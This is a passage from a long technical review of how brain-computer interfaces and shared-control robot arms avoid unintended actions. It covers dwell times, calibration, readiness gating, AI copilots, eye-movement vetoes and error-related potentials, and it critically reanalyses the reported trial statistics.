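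In the night recordings, even a long dwell time did not prevent unintended commands. Besides clicks, the woman's implant had an "escape" command that required more than 7.6 seconds of sustained activity. The decoder still produced 13 unintended escapes an hour. That is far fewer than the 245 unintended clicks, but a caregiver alarm triggered at that rate would go off about every five minutes, too often to be practical.

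Hysteresis solves the smaller problem of a device switching on and off repeatedly when readings hover near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and the readings are 0.72, 0.69, 0.71, 0.68 and 0.73. With one threshold, the device turns on three times in five readings. If it turns on above 0.70 and off only below 0.50, it turns on once. But if the first reading was a mistake, hysteresis keeps the device wrongly on for longer.

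### Making the command harder to produce by accident

A device can also act only when several signals indicate a command. Fatourechi and colleagues combined three EEG features from different frequency bands. Eye blinks mainly disturb low frequencies and muscle activity mainly disturbs high ones, so a single artifact is less likely to trigger all three detectors. Suppose two detectors each have a false positive rate of 2% and each detect 80% of real commands. If their errors are independent and the device acts only when both detect a command, the false positive rate falls to 0.04% and the detection rate falls to 64%.

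On recordings without large eye movements, the three-feature system detected 56% of commands and produced 1.2 false activations per 100 seconds, or about 43 an hour. During large eye movements, the false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.4%. At eight decisions a second, that is about 115 false activations an hour, which is much better than 576 but still a lot of unwanted movement for a robotic arm.

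For night use, Leinders and colleagues had the woman attempt a hand movement during one breath of her ventilator, rest during the next, and repeat this for about a minute and a half. A program called the caregiver only if it found enough correctly timed changes in the signal. This worked in 13 of 14 daytime trials and produced no false calls in 86 hours of night recordings. The team had used those recordings to develop the method, so this result somewhat overstates its reliability. Even on new data, zero false calls in 86 hours would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as one every 29 hours.

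Once she used it at home, there were false calls on 8% of the nights that caregivers logged and missed calls on 15%. The team shortened the sequence from 11 cycles to 10, which led to two false calls the following night. They changed it back because she preferred fewer false calls to fewer missed ones. A minute and a half is tolerable for calling a caregiver when there is no alternative, but it is too slow for steering an arm.

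### Letting the decoder say it isn't sure

Most decoders output a confidence score with each answer, so ignoring low-confidence answers seems natural. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Asynchronous Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tested whether this works. They trained a decoder on imagined left- and right-hand movements, then gave it recordings of people imagining foot or tongue movements, which it should reject.

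They measured success with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar signal looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen real command. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On recordings from nine people, the ordinary confidence score got 0.50, so the decoder was just as sure about imagined foot and tongue movements as about imagined hand movements. This is because the confidence score measures how clearly "left" beats "right", and foot imagery can resemble "left" much more than "right" without resembling either very closely.

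Liu and colleagues therefore added two other measures. One is the distance between the new signal and the training examples. The other is how abruptly the signal changes:

$$S_t = \lVert f_t - 2f_{t-1} + f_{t-2} \rVert$$

where $f_t$ is the list of features that the decoder extracts at time *t*. If the features drift steadily in one direction, *S* is zero, and if they suddenly change course, it is large. The idea is that a practiced command produces a fairly steady pattern. The combined score reached 0.70 on the nine-person dataset and 0.86 on another with four people. For one of the nine it stayed at 0.51.

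An AUROC of 0.70 still means that, when an unfamiliar signal is compared with a command, the unfamiliar signal looks more like a command 30% of the time. The rejection step also follows an initial check for rest, which processes eight windows a second and classified about 80% of them correctly. Liu and colleagues don't convert these results into false commands per hour. Imagining a foot movement on cue is also a limited substitute for the varied thoughts a person has in a day.

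### What calibrated confidence can promise

A confidence score is easier to use if it is calibrated, meaning that, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In *When to Act*, Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) studied calibration for a device meant to steady the movements of people with tremor or ataxia (poor coordination). Their model predicts which of 21 categories of action, such as "cut" or "pour", comes next in recordings of people cooking, based on the scene, the hands and the direction of gaze.

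The model was right 40% of the time, and its average calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was also about 40 percentage points. Since it was overconfident, its average confidence must have been around 80%. Gaus and colleagues reduced the gap to 4 points with isotonic regression, which uses separate data to estimate the actual accuracy at each confidence level. Accuracy stayed at about 40% because the correction adjusts the confidence without changing the answers.

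The device acts if the corrected confidence is at least a threshold τ, and otherwise holds back. This gives a simple guarantee:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{device acts}) \ge \tau - \varepsilon$$

where ε is the largest calibration error above the threshold. With τ at 0.80 and ε at 0.04, at least 76% of the device's actions would be correct. However, the 4 points that Gaus and colleagues measured are an average over all confidence levels, and the error among the most confident answers could be larger. The guarantee also lapses if new users differ from those in the data. The people in the cooking videos moved smoothly, and Gaus and colleagues acknowledge that people with tremor don't.

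They also replayed the predictions through a gate with smoothing, hysteresis and a cool-down. With a threshold of 0.5, calibration raised the share of correct actions from 62% to 80%. They call this a 47% improvement, which matches the fall in errors from 38% to 20%. The calibrated gate also acted less than half as often, so much of the gain may come from being stricter, and a higher threshold on the raw scores might have achieved something similar. The main benefit of calibration is that it lets a designer choose a sensible threshold in advance.

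A bigger gap for this question is that every window in this dataset comes just before a real action. The 80% therefore measures how often the device would help with the right action when the person was about to act, not how often it would act while the person sat still.

### A readiness score with a supervisor

In *NeuroCommitSSM*, Sultan, Sangani and colleagues (2026) combined most of these remedies in one system and did test it on rest. They recorded EEG, arm EMG and eye-tracking data from 32 adults (average age 25) who used their own arms to grasp a clock, pick up a bottle, switch a fan on or off, move a plant and wave. To test the model on new users, the team repeatedly trained it on 29 of 30 people and tested it on the one left out. They reserved the other two participants for trials with a robot.

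Every quarter of a second, the model analyzes the last two seconds of signal and estimates whether the person is acting, which of the five tasks they are doing, and a readiness score from 0 to 1. The model learned the readiness score from how close each moment was to the start of a movement. If the model estimates that the person is resting, the program sets the score to zero. The program uses dwell, hysteresis and a cool-down to turn the score into a "commit", its signal to go ahead.

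Before this filtering, the model misclassified 5.2% of rest windows as action. After it, the system made 0.75 false commits per 1,000 rest windows. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since a run of ten wrong windows counts ten times in the first and at most once in the second. Four windows start every second, or 14,400 an hour, so 0.75 per 1,000 comes to about 11 false commits per hour of continuous rest. This is the best result among the systems here that could plausibly drive an arm, although this system also used muscle signals.

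It also committed in only about 30% of trials. Sultan and colleagues say this is deliberate, because strict filtering rejects brief spikes. A transformer, the best-known type of model they compared it with, committed in 85% of trials but made 6.5 false commits per 1,000 rest windows, or about 93 an hour. They didn't compare the models at the same level of caution, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from a better readiness score and how much from stricter settings.

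Suppose someone tries to use the arm ten times an hour and rests in between. About three attempts would lead to a commit, alongside about 11 false commits, so nearly four in five commits would be unintended. With the transformer, the share would be more than nine in ten. This happens because rest is so much more common than action, and the same arithmetic applies to alarms about AI agents. A keyword or wake gesture that switches the detector on would help by reducing the time in which it can make false commits.

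The test without muscle signals is probably the most relevant to people with paralysis. False commits fell to 0.12 per 1,000 windows, fewer than two an hour, but commits occurred in only 14% of trials. Under the same conditions, one of the comparison models made about 80 false commits per 1,000 windows, or more than 1,100 an hour. So when a sensor is missing, the filtering errs toward inaction, which is safer but leaves a device that rarely responds.

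Even a well-timed commit can be to the wrong task. With all sensors working, the model identified the task correctly about 66% of the time. Sultan and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the safety of starting, since the gate doesn't rely on the task prediction. That's true of the timing, but a person who wanted the bottle could still get the clock.

### Checking whether the action is possible

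A feasibility check tests whether the robot can carry out the action. A camera has to see the target clearly, and the planning software has to find a path that avoids collisions and stays within the limits of the arm's joints. A supervisor combines the result with the commit signal and switches between three states. In HOLD the arm stays still, and in COMMIT it carries out the action. ASSIST is an intermediate state meant to make a feasible start possible. If the check fails during a movement, the supervisor aborts the movement.

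Sultan and colleagues replayed 42 recorded trials through a real robot arm, using each trial with four versions of the supervisor.

| Condition for starting | False starts | Aborted | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit signal only | 11.9% | 0% | 40.5% |
| Feasibility check only | 100% | 54.8% | 42.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 19.0% | 73.8% |
| Both, with stable feasibility and the ASSIST state | 2.4% | 2.4% | 97.6% |

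The second row shows that a robot that starts whenever it can will start every time the user is resting. A feasibility check, like a safety filter, doesn't detect whether the user wants anything.

The increase in successful trials, from 17 to 41, is large and statistically solid. The evidence on false starts is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because 11.9% is five trials and 2.4% is one. Even with the most favorable pairing of trials, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight.

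A successful trial takes about 47 seconds on average with the full supervisor and about 41 with the commit signal alone, so the extra checks add around six seconds. The paper reports times to success of 46.3 and 16.8 seconds, but these averages count every failed trial as zero seconds, which makes a supervisor that fails more often look faster. Dividing them by the success rates gives the times per successful trial.

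The full supervisor succeeded in 41 of 42 trials (97.6%), even though it needs a commit signal to start and the model committed in only 30% of trials in the main test. The two people whose recordings drove the robot may have had unusually clear signals, or the selection of trials may have favored clear ones. Either way, 97.6% is a poor guide to how often a new user's attempt would succeed.

### When the user notices the mistake

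There is some evidence that noticing what a device did changes a user's next signal, an effect that replaying recorded signals can't capture. Jeong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the cortical effect of false positive feedback on motor learning*, studied a rehabilitation exoskeleton that opens and closes the hand when the wearer imagines doing so. Movement that follows the wearer's intention is meant to help the brain relearn control after a stroke, so moving the hand during rest might teach the brain the wrong association.

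Twelve healthy people and four people with stroke used two versions of the system. In one, the exoskeleton also moved when the decoder fired during rest, while the other left out these false movements. The team measured blood oxygen near the surface of the brain to estimate how active each area was. In the healthy group, the motor area responded more strongly to imagined movement in the version without false movements. The response was weakest in attempts right after a false movement, although its peak wasn't significantly lower than in other attempts with the same version.

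The people with stroke showed a broadly similar pattern, but with only four of them, the differences in peak activity weren't significant. Jeong and colleagues measured brain activity during training but didn't test whether hand function improved, so the effect on learning is only a reasonable guess. One healthy participant, whom the team excluded as an outlier, responded more strongly after false movements, possibly because the errors made that person try harder. Some earlier studies had also found that false feedback can help beginners.

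Faller and colleagues had the same worry in their arrow test. When the arrow pointed away from the target, users saw an artificial display that never showed a false activation, partly because noticing errors might have disturbed their EEG. That was sensible for training, but even the live results come from people who didn't know how often the device would have acted unasked.

Sultan and colleagues acknowledge that replay can't replace tests with live users, who adapt, get tired and gain or lose trust in the device. Users might learn to produce clearer signals once they see what works. But someone whose arm fails to respond to seven attempts out of ten will probably strain harder, which adds muscle activity to the recording and makes the signal less like the data the designers used to set the thresholds.

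## Laboratory trials of blending user commands with automation

Shared control has to be tested in live trials because recorded signals can't show how a user responds when an arm starts to help. In most of these trials, people complete more tasks with help than without it. It is harder to tell whether the device did what the person wanted or whether the task allowed few other actions.

### Two people with implants

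Downey and colleagues tested their blending system with a 54-year-old woman and a 28-year-old man, neither of whom could control a robotic arm well without assistance. The woman had had electrode arrays in her motor cortex for 31 months. She had once controlled ten separate movements, but her signals had worsened and she could now control only four: moving the hand in three directions and opening or closing it. The man's arrays were behind the motor cortex, which probably made his commands noisier.

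The main task was to pick up a cube from the left side of a table and place it on a box on the right within two minutes. The cubes were between 2.5 and 10 cm wide. The team ran sets of three trials with and without the computer's help in random order, and didn't tell the participants which was which. The participants noticed when the help was active anyway, so their expectations may have influenced how they rated the difficulty. Even in the trials without help, the computer kept the wrist at a fixed angle.

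With help, the woman succeeded in 28 of 36 trials (78%), compared with 8 of 36 (22%) without it. The man succeeded in 11 of 24 (46%) with help and in none of 24 without. On a difficulty scale from 1 to 10, both rated the task a little over 4 with help and about 8 without.

Most of the benefit came just before the grasp. In the woman's successful trials, the hand typically traveled 0.70 meters before its first attempt to grasp when she had help, and 2.04 meters when she didn't. With help, the hand also moved more slowly near the table, where a fast hand tended to knock the cube away. Once she had the cube, she steered alone again, and she carried it about the same distance in both conditions. During this phase, the software ignored brief commands to open the hand, much as filters keep stray signals from triggering a device. She still dropped the cube in six of her 28 successful trials with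 help, and in one of her eight without.

The man then had to lift one of two cubes that lay 10 cm apart. Just before each trial, the team told him which one to lift but didn't tell the software. He lifted the correct cube in 22 of 24 trials with the software's help (92%) and in 11 of 24 without it (46%). His typical time for a successful trial fell from 26 seconds to 8 with help.

### Who controls the hand near the object

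The cone-shaped zone of assistance, or envelope, extended 25 cm out from the object. Inside it, the user's share of control was

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-aD+o}}$$

where *D* is the distance to the grasping position along the middle of the cone, scaled to run from 1 at the outer edge to 0 at the grasp. The team set *a* to 11.6 and *o* to 6.9 by hand. (Here α is the user's share, whereas in the earlier formula for linear blending it was the robot's.)

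At the edge of the envelope, the exponent is −11.6 + 6.9 = −4.7, which gives the user a share of 0.99. Halfway in, the exponent is 1.1 and the user's share is 0.25. At the grasping position, the user's share is 0.001, so the robot has almost complete control of the hand's position. The user and the robot have equal shares about 15 cm from the grasping position.

The user could still veto the software's choice by steering out of the envelope, and a video from the trial shows the man moving away from the wrong cube after the software had selected it. This works well early on, but the formula makes it harder the longer the user waits. Suppose the user pulls back at 10 cm per second while the robot pushes forward at 5. With equal shares of control, the hand retreats at 2.5 cm per second. Halfway into the envelope, where the user's share is 0.25, the hand keeps advancing at 1.25 cm per second.

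The user's other safeguard was the command to close the hand. The software kept the hand open during the approach and ignored this command until the hand reached the grasping position, then closed the hand only when the user gave the command. A user who realized at the last moment that this was the wrong cube could leave it in place by not closing the hand. But according to the formula, that user would have trouble moving the hand away, because only a thousandth of the steering command would take effect.

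Earlier designs gave users less control. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* describes some in which a brain signal triggers a fully programmed takeover. Downey and colleagues describe a system by Katyal and colleagues in which a user with an implant steered the arm until it came close to an object. The robot then finished the approach and grasped the object by itself, and the user couldn't abort. The system handled only one object and didn't infer whether the user wanted it, so it would have grasped a cup even if the user was only reaching past it.

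Vogel and colleagues had the user switch between steering the arm and running a program. The user moved the arm in two directions without help, and used a separate brain command to start the next step of a drinking routine, such as lifting the bottle or tilting it. The program waited for another command after each step, so the user had a decision at every stage, but it could only help with drinking from a bottle.

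### A copilot for a cursor

People with a scalp-based BCI have more to gain from help, because their signals are worse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, tested two kinds of AI assistant with three healthy people and one man paralyzed from the waist down. The man attempted to move his left leg to send a cursor left, his right leg to send it right, and both legs to send it up. He kept still to move it down, so the decoder had no separate output for rest. The healthy participants actually moved their hands and feet.

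The cursor task had nine possible targets, eight in a ring and one in the center. The first copilot is a neural network that receives the cursor's position and the decoded velocity but not the correct target. It gives every target a strength between 0 and 1, and each target then pulls on the cursor as if by electric attraction. The sum of the pulls is the copilot's velocity, and the cursor moves at

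$$v = 0.6\,v_{\text{user}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{copilot}}$$

The weights stay fixed while the pulls change. When the goal is uncertain, the network can still help, as hindsight optimization does, by letting several targets pull at once. Lee and colleagues trained it entirely with a simulated user, which aimed for the target, took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to change direction and often veered well off course. The network earned reward when the cursor got closer to the correct target.

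A participant scored a hit by keeping the cursor on a target 2.3 cm wide for half a second. The preprint reports a 4.3-fold increase in hits per minute for the paralyzed man and a 2.3-fold increase for the healthy group. The published paper's abstract, reprinted in *Brain-AI System Translates Thoughts Into Movement*, reports a 3.9-fold increase for the man.

As with the implants, the copilot helped mostly at the end of the movement. It didn't significantly shorten the time participants took to first touch the target, but it cut the median time they then needed to settle on it from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. So the user mostly found the target, and the copilot kept the cursor from sliding off.

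Lee and colleagues point out that the copilot inferred the correct goal in every successful trial. This is nearly true by definition, since a trial could end only with a hit on the correct target or after 24 seconds. Pausing on a wrong target used up time but didn't count as an error, whereas on a real screen the same pause might have sent an unfinished email.

### A copilot for a robotic arm

The second copilot divides the task with the user instead of blending commands. The user steers the arm across a table at up to 5 cm per second, while software sets its height. A camera and an object-detection model locate four colored blocks and four crosses. The arm picks up any block it comes within 2.54 cm of, and puts the block down when it comes within 2.54 cm of a cross. After each action, it waits at least five seconds before starting another. In the control condition, the user triggers a grasp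 by keeping the arm within a 6 cm radius for four seconds, and the arm then reaches down at its average position over that time.

In the first task, the man had to move a specified block to a specified cross. According to the supplement to the published version, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), he succeeded in 10 of 32 trials with the copilot and in none of 32 without it. The healthy participants together succeeded in 63 of 80 trials with it and 25 of 80 without it.

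Part of this gain probably comes from how hard the control condition is. Holding an arm steady for four seconds is among the hardest tasks for a noisy decoder, and the blocks are only 2.9 cm wide, so a small error in the average position means a missed grasp. Testing a copilot that corrected the aim but still waited for the user's command would have shown how much of the gain came from correcting the aim and how much from acting without a command.

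In the second task, participants moved all four blocks to assigned crosses in a set order. The man did this seven times, always with the copilot, and typically took about six and a half minutes. The often-quoted 93% is the share of blocks that were on the correct cross at the end of these trials, which is consistent with 26 of 28. It doesn't measure how many of his actions were correct, because he could put a wrongly chosen block back and try again. The team left out trials in which the gripper dropped or misplaced a block because of poor calibration.

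UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) states that a participant couldn't complete the arm task without AI. The evidence comes from the one-block task, which he failed 32 times without the copilot. He would almost certainly have failed to move four blocks as well, but the supplement lists no four-block trials without the copilot, so this wasn't measured.

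For four of the man's seven trials, the team used a stricter rule. The arm acted only if the nearby block or cross also scored highest on a measure that took his steering direction into account. This simple check of intent worked badly. The arm twice failed to put a block down on a cross it had reached, and once picked up the wrong block. With a signal this noisy, the steering direction at one moment is weak evidence of what the user wants.

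### Guessing the goal from the scene

Other recent trials use hand controls, so researchers can measure the value of the help without the noise of a brain signal. *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) had 13 able-bodied people steer a two-armed mobile robot through tasks of two to five steps, such as putting away toys. While the user steers, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, lists what the user might be trying to do and picks the most likely option. The system queries the model several times and makes a suggestion only if enough of the answers agree. The user accepts or rejects the suggestion with a key. If the user accepts, the robot carries out that step alone and then returns control.

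Assistance that often guesses the wrong target can be much worse than none. Participants completed 88.9% of tasks with Casper and 76.4% without help, but only 40% and 45% with two older methods of guessing the target, even though all three systems used the same software to carry out the movements. One older method picks the object closest to the hand, and the other updates its probabilities from the hand's path. In one test, a user was bringing pasta to a pan, and the older methods chose a box of sweetener that was closer to the hand.

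A confirmation key makes this much less risky, because the robot acts only with the user's approval. But Liu and colleagues' participants could press a key reliably. If a BCI user had to answer through a decoder that is right 70% of the time, the robot would carry out 30% of its wrong suggestions.

*Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve wheelchair users, who are much closer to the people who would use such an arm. The participants made popcorn and took a drink with a robotic arm, both with an ordinary joystick and with help from a camera-guided controller. The help raised success, saved time and reduced workload, although not everyone preferred it. So automation can help even when the user's commands are clean, as they are with a joystick.

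Automation may also help only by reducing the user's effort. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, an editorial, summarizes work by Douglas and colleagues in which more autonomy reduced the workload of BCI users while accuracy held steady.

Zhang and colleagues' augmented-reality arm gives the automation the largest role of all, since the user only chooses an object and an action. All 18 participants completed the three-step drawer and oven tasks and the two-step drinking task. But the team didn't test direct control, so we can't tell how much the automation added. The near-perfect scores are also a poor measure of whether the arm got the right command. If mistakes had been final, only about 30% of participants would have completed eight commands without one at the live accuracy of 86%. The scores must therefore reflect how well the arm carried out a step once it had received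 the right command.

In the drinking task, the arm's two movements took about 39 of the 112 seconds needed to complete the task. Much of the remaining time presumably went on selecting objects, imagining movements and waiting for the decoder.

### Few people and familiar objects

Repeated trials with one person can give solid evidence about that person. All ten of the paralyzed man's successes came when he was using the arm copilot. If the copilot had made no difference, the probability of that would have been less than one in a thousand. The woman's improvement with the implant is just as hard to attribute to chance.

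The trials by Downey and colleagues and Lee and colleagues together included three people with paralysis, and all three did better with automated help. At the usual 95% confidence level, this result is compatible with a method that helps only 37% of people with paralysis.

The true picture may be less favorable, because the EEG team selected for strong signals. It tested two more people with spinal cord injuries for a day each and dropped both because their attempted leg movements didn't produce clear enough signals. The team notes that other movements might have worked, but it didn't look for any. It also excluded a day when the man had strong phantom pain and the team couldn't train a usable decoder for him. Excluding that day is reasonable in a test of copilots, but someone who depends on the arm would still have needed it then.

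Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, adds that the tasks weren't designed to resemble daily life. The test setups were also convenient for the software. Downey and colleagues gave their software models of the test objects, chose the grasping positions by hand and programmed in the cube's destination. The cursor copilot had all nine target positions in advance. The arm copilot's detector can search for other kinds of object, but in the trial it searched only for small cubes and crosses. Zhang and colleagues trained their policy on nine tasks, eight of which were the steps in the user study.

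Familiar objects make grasping easier for the automation and reduce the number of things the user could want. Grasping and inferring the user's goal would both be harder at a kitchen counter with thirty items on it, and none of these trials shows how quickly performance would fall.

### Whose success was it?

When the table holds one cube and one box, a robot could ignore the user's commands and still succeed every time. The rise in the woman's success rate from 22% to 78% therefore shows that she and the robot together moved cubes better than she did alone, but not that the arm followed her commands more closely. Testing that would require giving the user a choice that the software has no information about, and comparing the score with that of a robot that moves without error but ignores the user's commands.

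| Task | Possible choices | Robot that ignores the user | User without help | User with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube, woman with implant | 1 | up to 100% | 22% | 78% |
| One cube, man with implant | 1 | up to 100% | 0% | 46% |
| Two cubes, man with implant | 2 | up to 50% | 46% | 92% |
| Four blocks and four crosses, man with EEG cap | 16 | up to 6% | 0% | 31% |

In the two-cube task, a robot choosing by coin toss could have scored slightly higher than the man did without help, so success rate alone is a poor measure of whether a device follows its user. With help, he lifted a cube in 23 trials, and it was the right one in 22. Choosing at random would do that well about three times in a million, so his commands clearly decided which cube the hand went to.

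The man with the EEG cap also did far better than chance, succeeding in ten of the 32 trials, while a robot acting without his input would have succeeded in about two. But he failed in the other 22, so his intent influenced the arm without reliably controlling it.

Automated help can also change how users fail. Without it, the man with the implant failed 13 times, either by pushing the cube out of reach or by running out of time, but he never lifted the wrong cube. With help he failed only twice, but in one of those failures the arm lifted the wrong cube. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but outside the laboratory, picking up the wrong object could be worse than failing to pick anything up.

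The clearest way to raise success by serving the user's intent is to decode that intent more accurately. UCSF Health attributes its participant's control of a robotic arm to a decoder that adapts as the brain's activity changes. Such an improvement doesn't require the automation to guess a goal.

All of these figures come from tasks in which the person wanted to move something, usually something the experimenters had chosen. None of the trials measured what happens when the user changes their mind halfway, wants to reach past an object, or wants to do nothing. The arm copilot would be bad at reaching past an object, because it is designed to pick up any block it comes within 2.54 cm of. In the four-block task, the blocks could be about 5 cm apart, which leaves almost no room to steer between two of them. The blending system would pull the hand toward the object but leave the hand open. Downey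 and colleagues note that a user may also want to push an object rather than grasp it, and they suggest letting users switch the help off. Even doing nothing would be difficult for the man with the EEG cap, because keeping still was his command for moving down.

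## Laboratory trials of stop signals, error signals and unlock commands

Without a veto, the man with the EEG cap could not signal "stop", because even keeping still was a command to move.

Clausen and colleagues, who want a veto in every semi-autonomous device, are mainly concerned with responsibility. When a robot shares control with a brain, it becomes hard to tell where an action came from, but they argue that someone can still be liable for an injury. A user could be negligent by failing to use a veto, or by doing something risky with an unpredictable robot, such as picking up a baby. In the second case, the user would be responsible despite having no control at the moment of the injury, just as a driver who knowingly skips anti-seizure medication is responsible for a crash during a seizure. Manufacturers are responsible for the design and for what they tell buyers about the risks.

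Clausen and colleagues argue that whether a device is safe, ethical and legal to use in a given situation depends on how reliable the veto is there. They also suggest recording what the device does, to help courts distinguish malfunction from misuse, though they admit that constant recording invades privacy and that nobody collects such data from people without a BCI. Courts could use the log to see when a user gave a stop signal, but not to tell whether a user who gave none had noticed the movement in time.

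*Volitional Inhibition and Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Mirabella, 2012) had already argued for a veto on biological grounds. People often cancel actions, for example when a car appears as they are about to step into the road. A prosthesis that can start movements but not cancel them restores only part of a person's control over movement.

### Stopping a hand with a glance

Witkowski and colleagues tested their eye-movement veto with 12 healthy volunteers who had never used a BCI. Each wore the exoskeleton on the right hand and watched a screen. A green square meant "imagine grasping" and a red one meant "don't move". Each color appeared 24 times, for five seconds at a time. Participants used only EEG to control the exoskeleton in one condition, and could also reopen the hand with a sideways glance in the other.

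The team counted a safety violation whenever the hand closed by more than 25% during a red square. Most everyday objects are smaller than 75% of the hand's full span, so a hand a quarter closed shouldn't be pressing on anything. A full closure took five seconds, so the user had about 1.25 seconds to notice the movement and look aside.

| | EEG alone | EEG with eye veto |
|---|---|---|
| Red squares with a safety violation | 45.9% | 10.1% |
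| Average closure during red squares | 36.1% | 12.3% |
| Furthest closure during a red square | 62% | 28% |
| Average closure during green squares | 63.6% | 60.8% |

The violations that remained were small. A closure of 28% means that the user stopped the hand about 0.15 seconds too late. Intended closing barely changed, and the difference in the bottom row isn't statistically significant, so participants can't have vetoed many movements that they wanted. (The figures in that row are how far the hand closed on average, and not how often people succeeded.)

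However, the veto did not make the decoder itself more reliable. Participants used their eyes in about 61% of trials, which would be a lot of work in everyday tasks such as holding a fork. They also saw a red square when the hand was supposed to stay open. In the pauses between squares, the false positive rate fell only from 29% to 23%. Perhaps people didn't bother to correct the hand without an instruction, or weren't watching it as closely. Either way, the 10% figure comes from users who were looking at the hand and knew it shouldn't move.

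Crea and colleagues timed only the start of movements, but Nann, Peekhaus and colleagues (2020) measured how quickly people could stop them in *Feasibility and Safety of Bilateral Hybrid EEG/EOG Brain/Neural–Machine Interaction*. Eight healthy people and four with tetraplegia controlled two exoskeletons drawn on a screen. On average, the healthy group stopped a closing hand in 0.92 seconds and the group with tetraplegia in 0.78 seconds. The second group didn't necessarily react faster, because they did their stopping trials in a separate block with no other commands to think about. One of the four sometimes took more than two seconds, and he was also the only one who said he wouldn't want to use the system in real life.

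Nann and colleagues counted a stop as safe if it came within two seconds, the time the hands in their study took to close completely. This is a much looser standard than the 25% limit. After 0.92 seconds, a hand that closes in two seconds is 46% closed, while the five-second exoskeleton would be only 18% closed. A veto is therefore effective partly because the device moves slowly. The reaction times are also optimistic, because the participants were following an instruction to stop, and a real user would first have to notice that something was wrong.

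Their system also shows the risk of using one signal for several commands. A glance of less than a second stopped or reopened the hand, and one of more than a second switched control to the other hand. A startled user who looked aside for more than a second would therefore switch hands instead of stopping. If the system detected a stop signal and an imagined grasp at the same time, the stop signal took priority, which seems clearly right.

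### Why the veto needs its own signal

The advantage of an independent channel is easiest to see with numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the decoder starts an unwanted movement and *q* the chance that the device misses the user's stop signal. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance that both happen is

$$P(\text{unstopped movement}) = p \times q$$

In the study by Crea and colleagues, the false alarm rate was 17.0% for EEG, and the system recognized 94.3% of deliberate eye movements, so it missed 5.7%. Using these error rates as *p* and *q*, the chance of an unstopped movement is 0.17 × 0.057, or about 1%, if the failures are independent. If a common cause, such as a loose electrode, meant that the stop signal failed only when the decoder was also wrong, the chance would be 5.7%, almost six times as high, with each signal's own error rate unchanged.

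A second EEG command would probably share many failures with the first. An eye signal shares fewer, but it isn't fully independent of the EEG. A drowsy user may produce messier EEG and be slower to notice the hand moving, and large eye movements disturb EEG. Witkowski and colleagues say that researchers still need to study how attention and alertness affect the veto.

Nann and colleagues' results illustrate how much an eye signal can add to EEG. Choosing the left or right hand with a long glance worked every time. When the team reanalyzed the recordings to try to decode that choice from EEG instead, accuracy among the people with tetraplegia was 51%, about chance.

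Nobody has yet shown that the eye veto on the whole-arm exoskeleton is dependable. Participants could reset the exoskeleton at any moment by looking left, but Crea and colleagues state that they didn't investigate how reliable or practical this was. The eye signal also had a false alarm rate of 5.7%. A false alarm causes a short delay in a laboratory, but at dinner, where people glance sideways at whoever is speaking, it could trigger a reset while the arm is holding a full cup. The safest response then might be to stay still rather than return to the start.

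### Detecting that the user saw a mistake

A glance is a deliberate act, and some people with advanced paralysis can't move their eyes reliably. The error-related potential needs no deliberate effort. It is a brief change in the EEG after a person notices an error, including someone else's. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews more than a decade of attempts to use it. A machine can use the signal to correct its last action or as feedback to learn from.

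Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues tried the first of these uses with a robot called Baxter in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017). A light showed the participant which of two objects was correct. Baxter then picked one at random, with a 70% chance of being right, and swung its arm toward it. A switch under the arm recorded the moment it began to move, and the computer collected the next 800 milliseconds of EEG. It then checked the recording for an error signal, which took another 10 to 30 milliseconds. If it found one, the arm switched to the other object.

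The computer learned to recognize each person's signal from only 50 trials. The team set its threshold to favor catching errors over avoiding false alarms, because a missed error could break something or hurt someone.

Correcting the robot, Baxter, didn't work very well. The team analyzed four people who corrected it live, leaving out a fifth who had been meditating. When the computer went back over their recordings with all the data available, its decisions would have led Baxter to the correct object in 64% of trials, and live results were worse. Baxter was right 70% of the time on its own, so it would have done better ignoring the person. That comparison is more useful than the one Salazar-Gomez and colleagues make with a chance level of 56%.

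### What false vetoes cost

The reason is that most of Baxter's choices were already correct, so false alarms had more opportunities to do damage than real detections had to help. If the robot is right with probability *c*, the detector catches a share *t* of errors, and it leaves a share *s* of correct choices alone, then after corrections the robot is right with probability

$$c\,s + (1-c)\,t$$

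Later detectors are better than the one used with Baxter. Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019), in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, report a *t* of 70% and an *s* of 86.8%. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* reports that the two rates averaged about 90% with a real robot, although individual participants ranged from 73% to 98%. The table applies the formula to these figures, assuming that both rates are 90% for the second detector.

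| Robot right by itself | After reversals, *t* = 70%, *s* = 86.8% | After reversals, *t* = *s* = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82% | 90% |
| 90% | 85% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 90% |

Both detectors would help a robot as inaccurate as Baxter, but a detector of fixed quality becomes harmful as the robot improves. With the less accurate detector, reversals start to do harm once the robot is right more than about 84% of the time, compared with 90% for the better one.

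The harm is smaller if the robot pauses and asks instead of switching to the other option. But with the first detector, a robot that is right 95% of the time would still pause about 16 times in every 100 actions, and 12 or 13 of those pauses would be unnecessary. The detector would also miss one or two of the robot's five errors. People might accept this many pauses when the arm is holding a knife, but probably not when it is passing a napkin.

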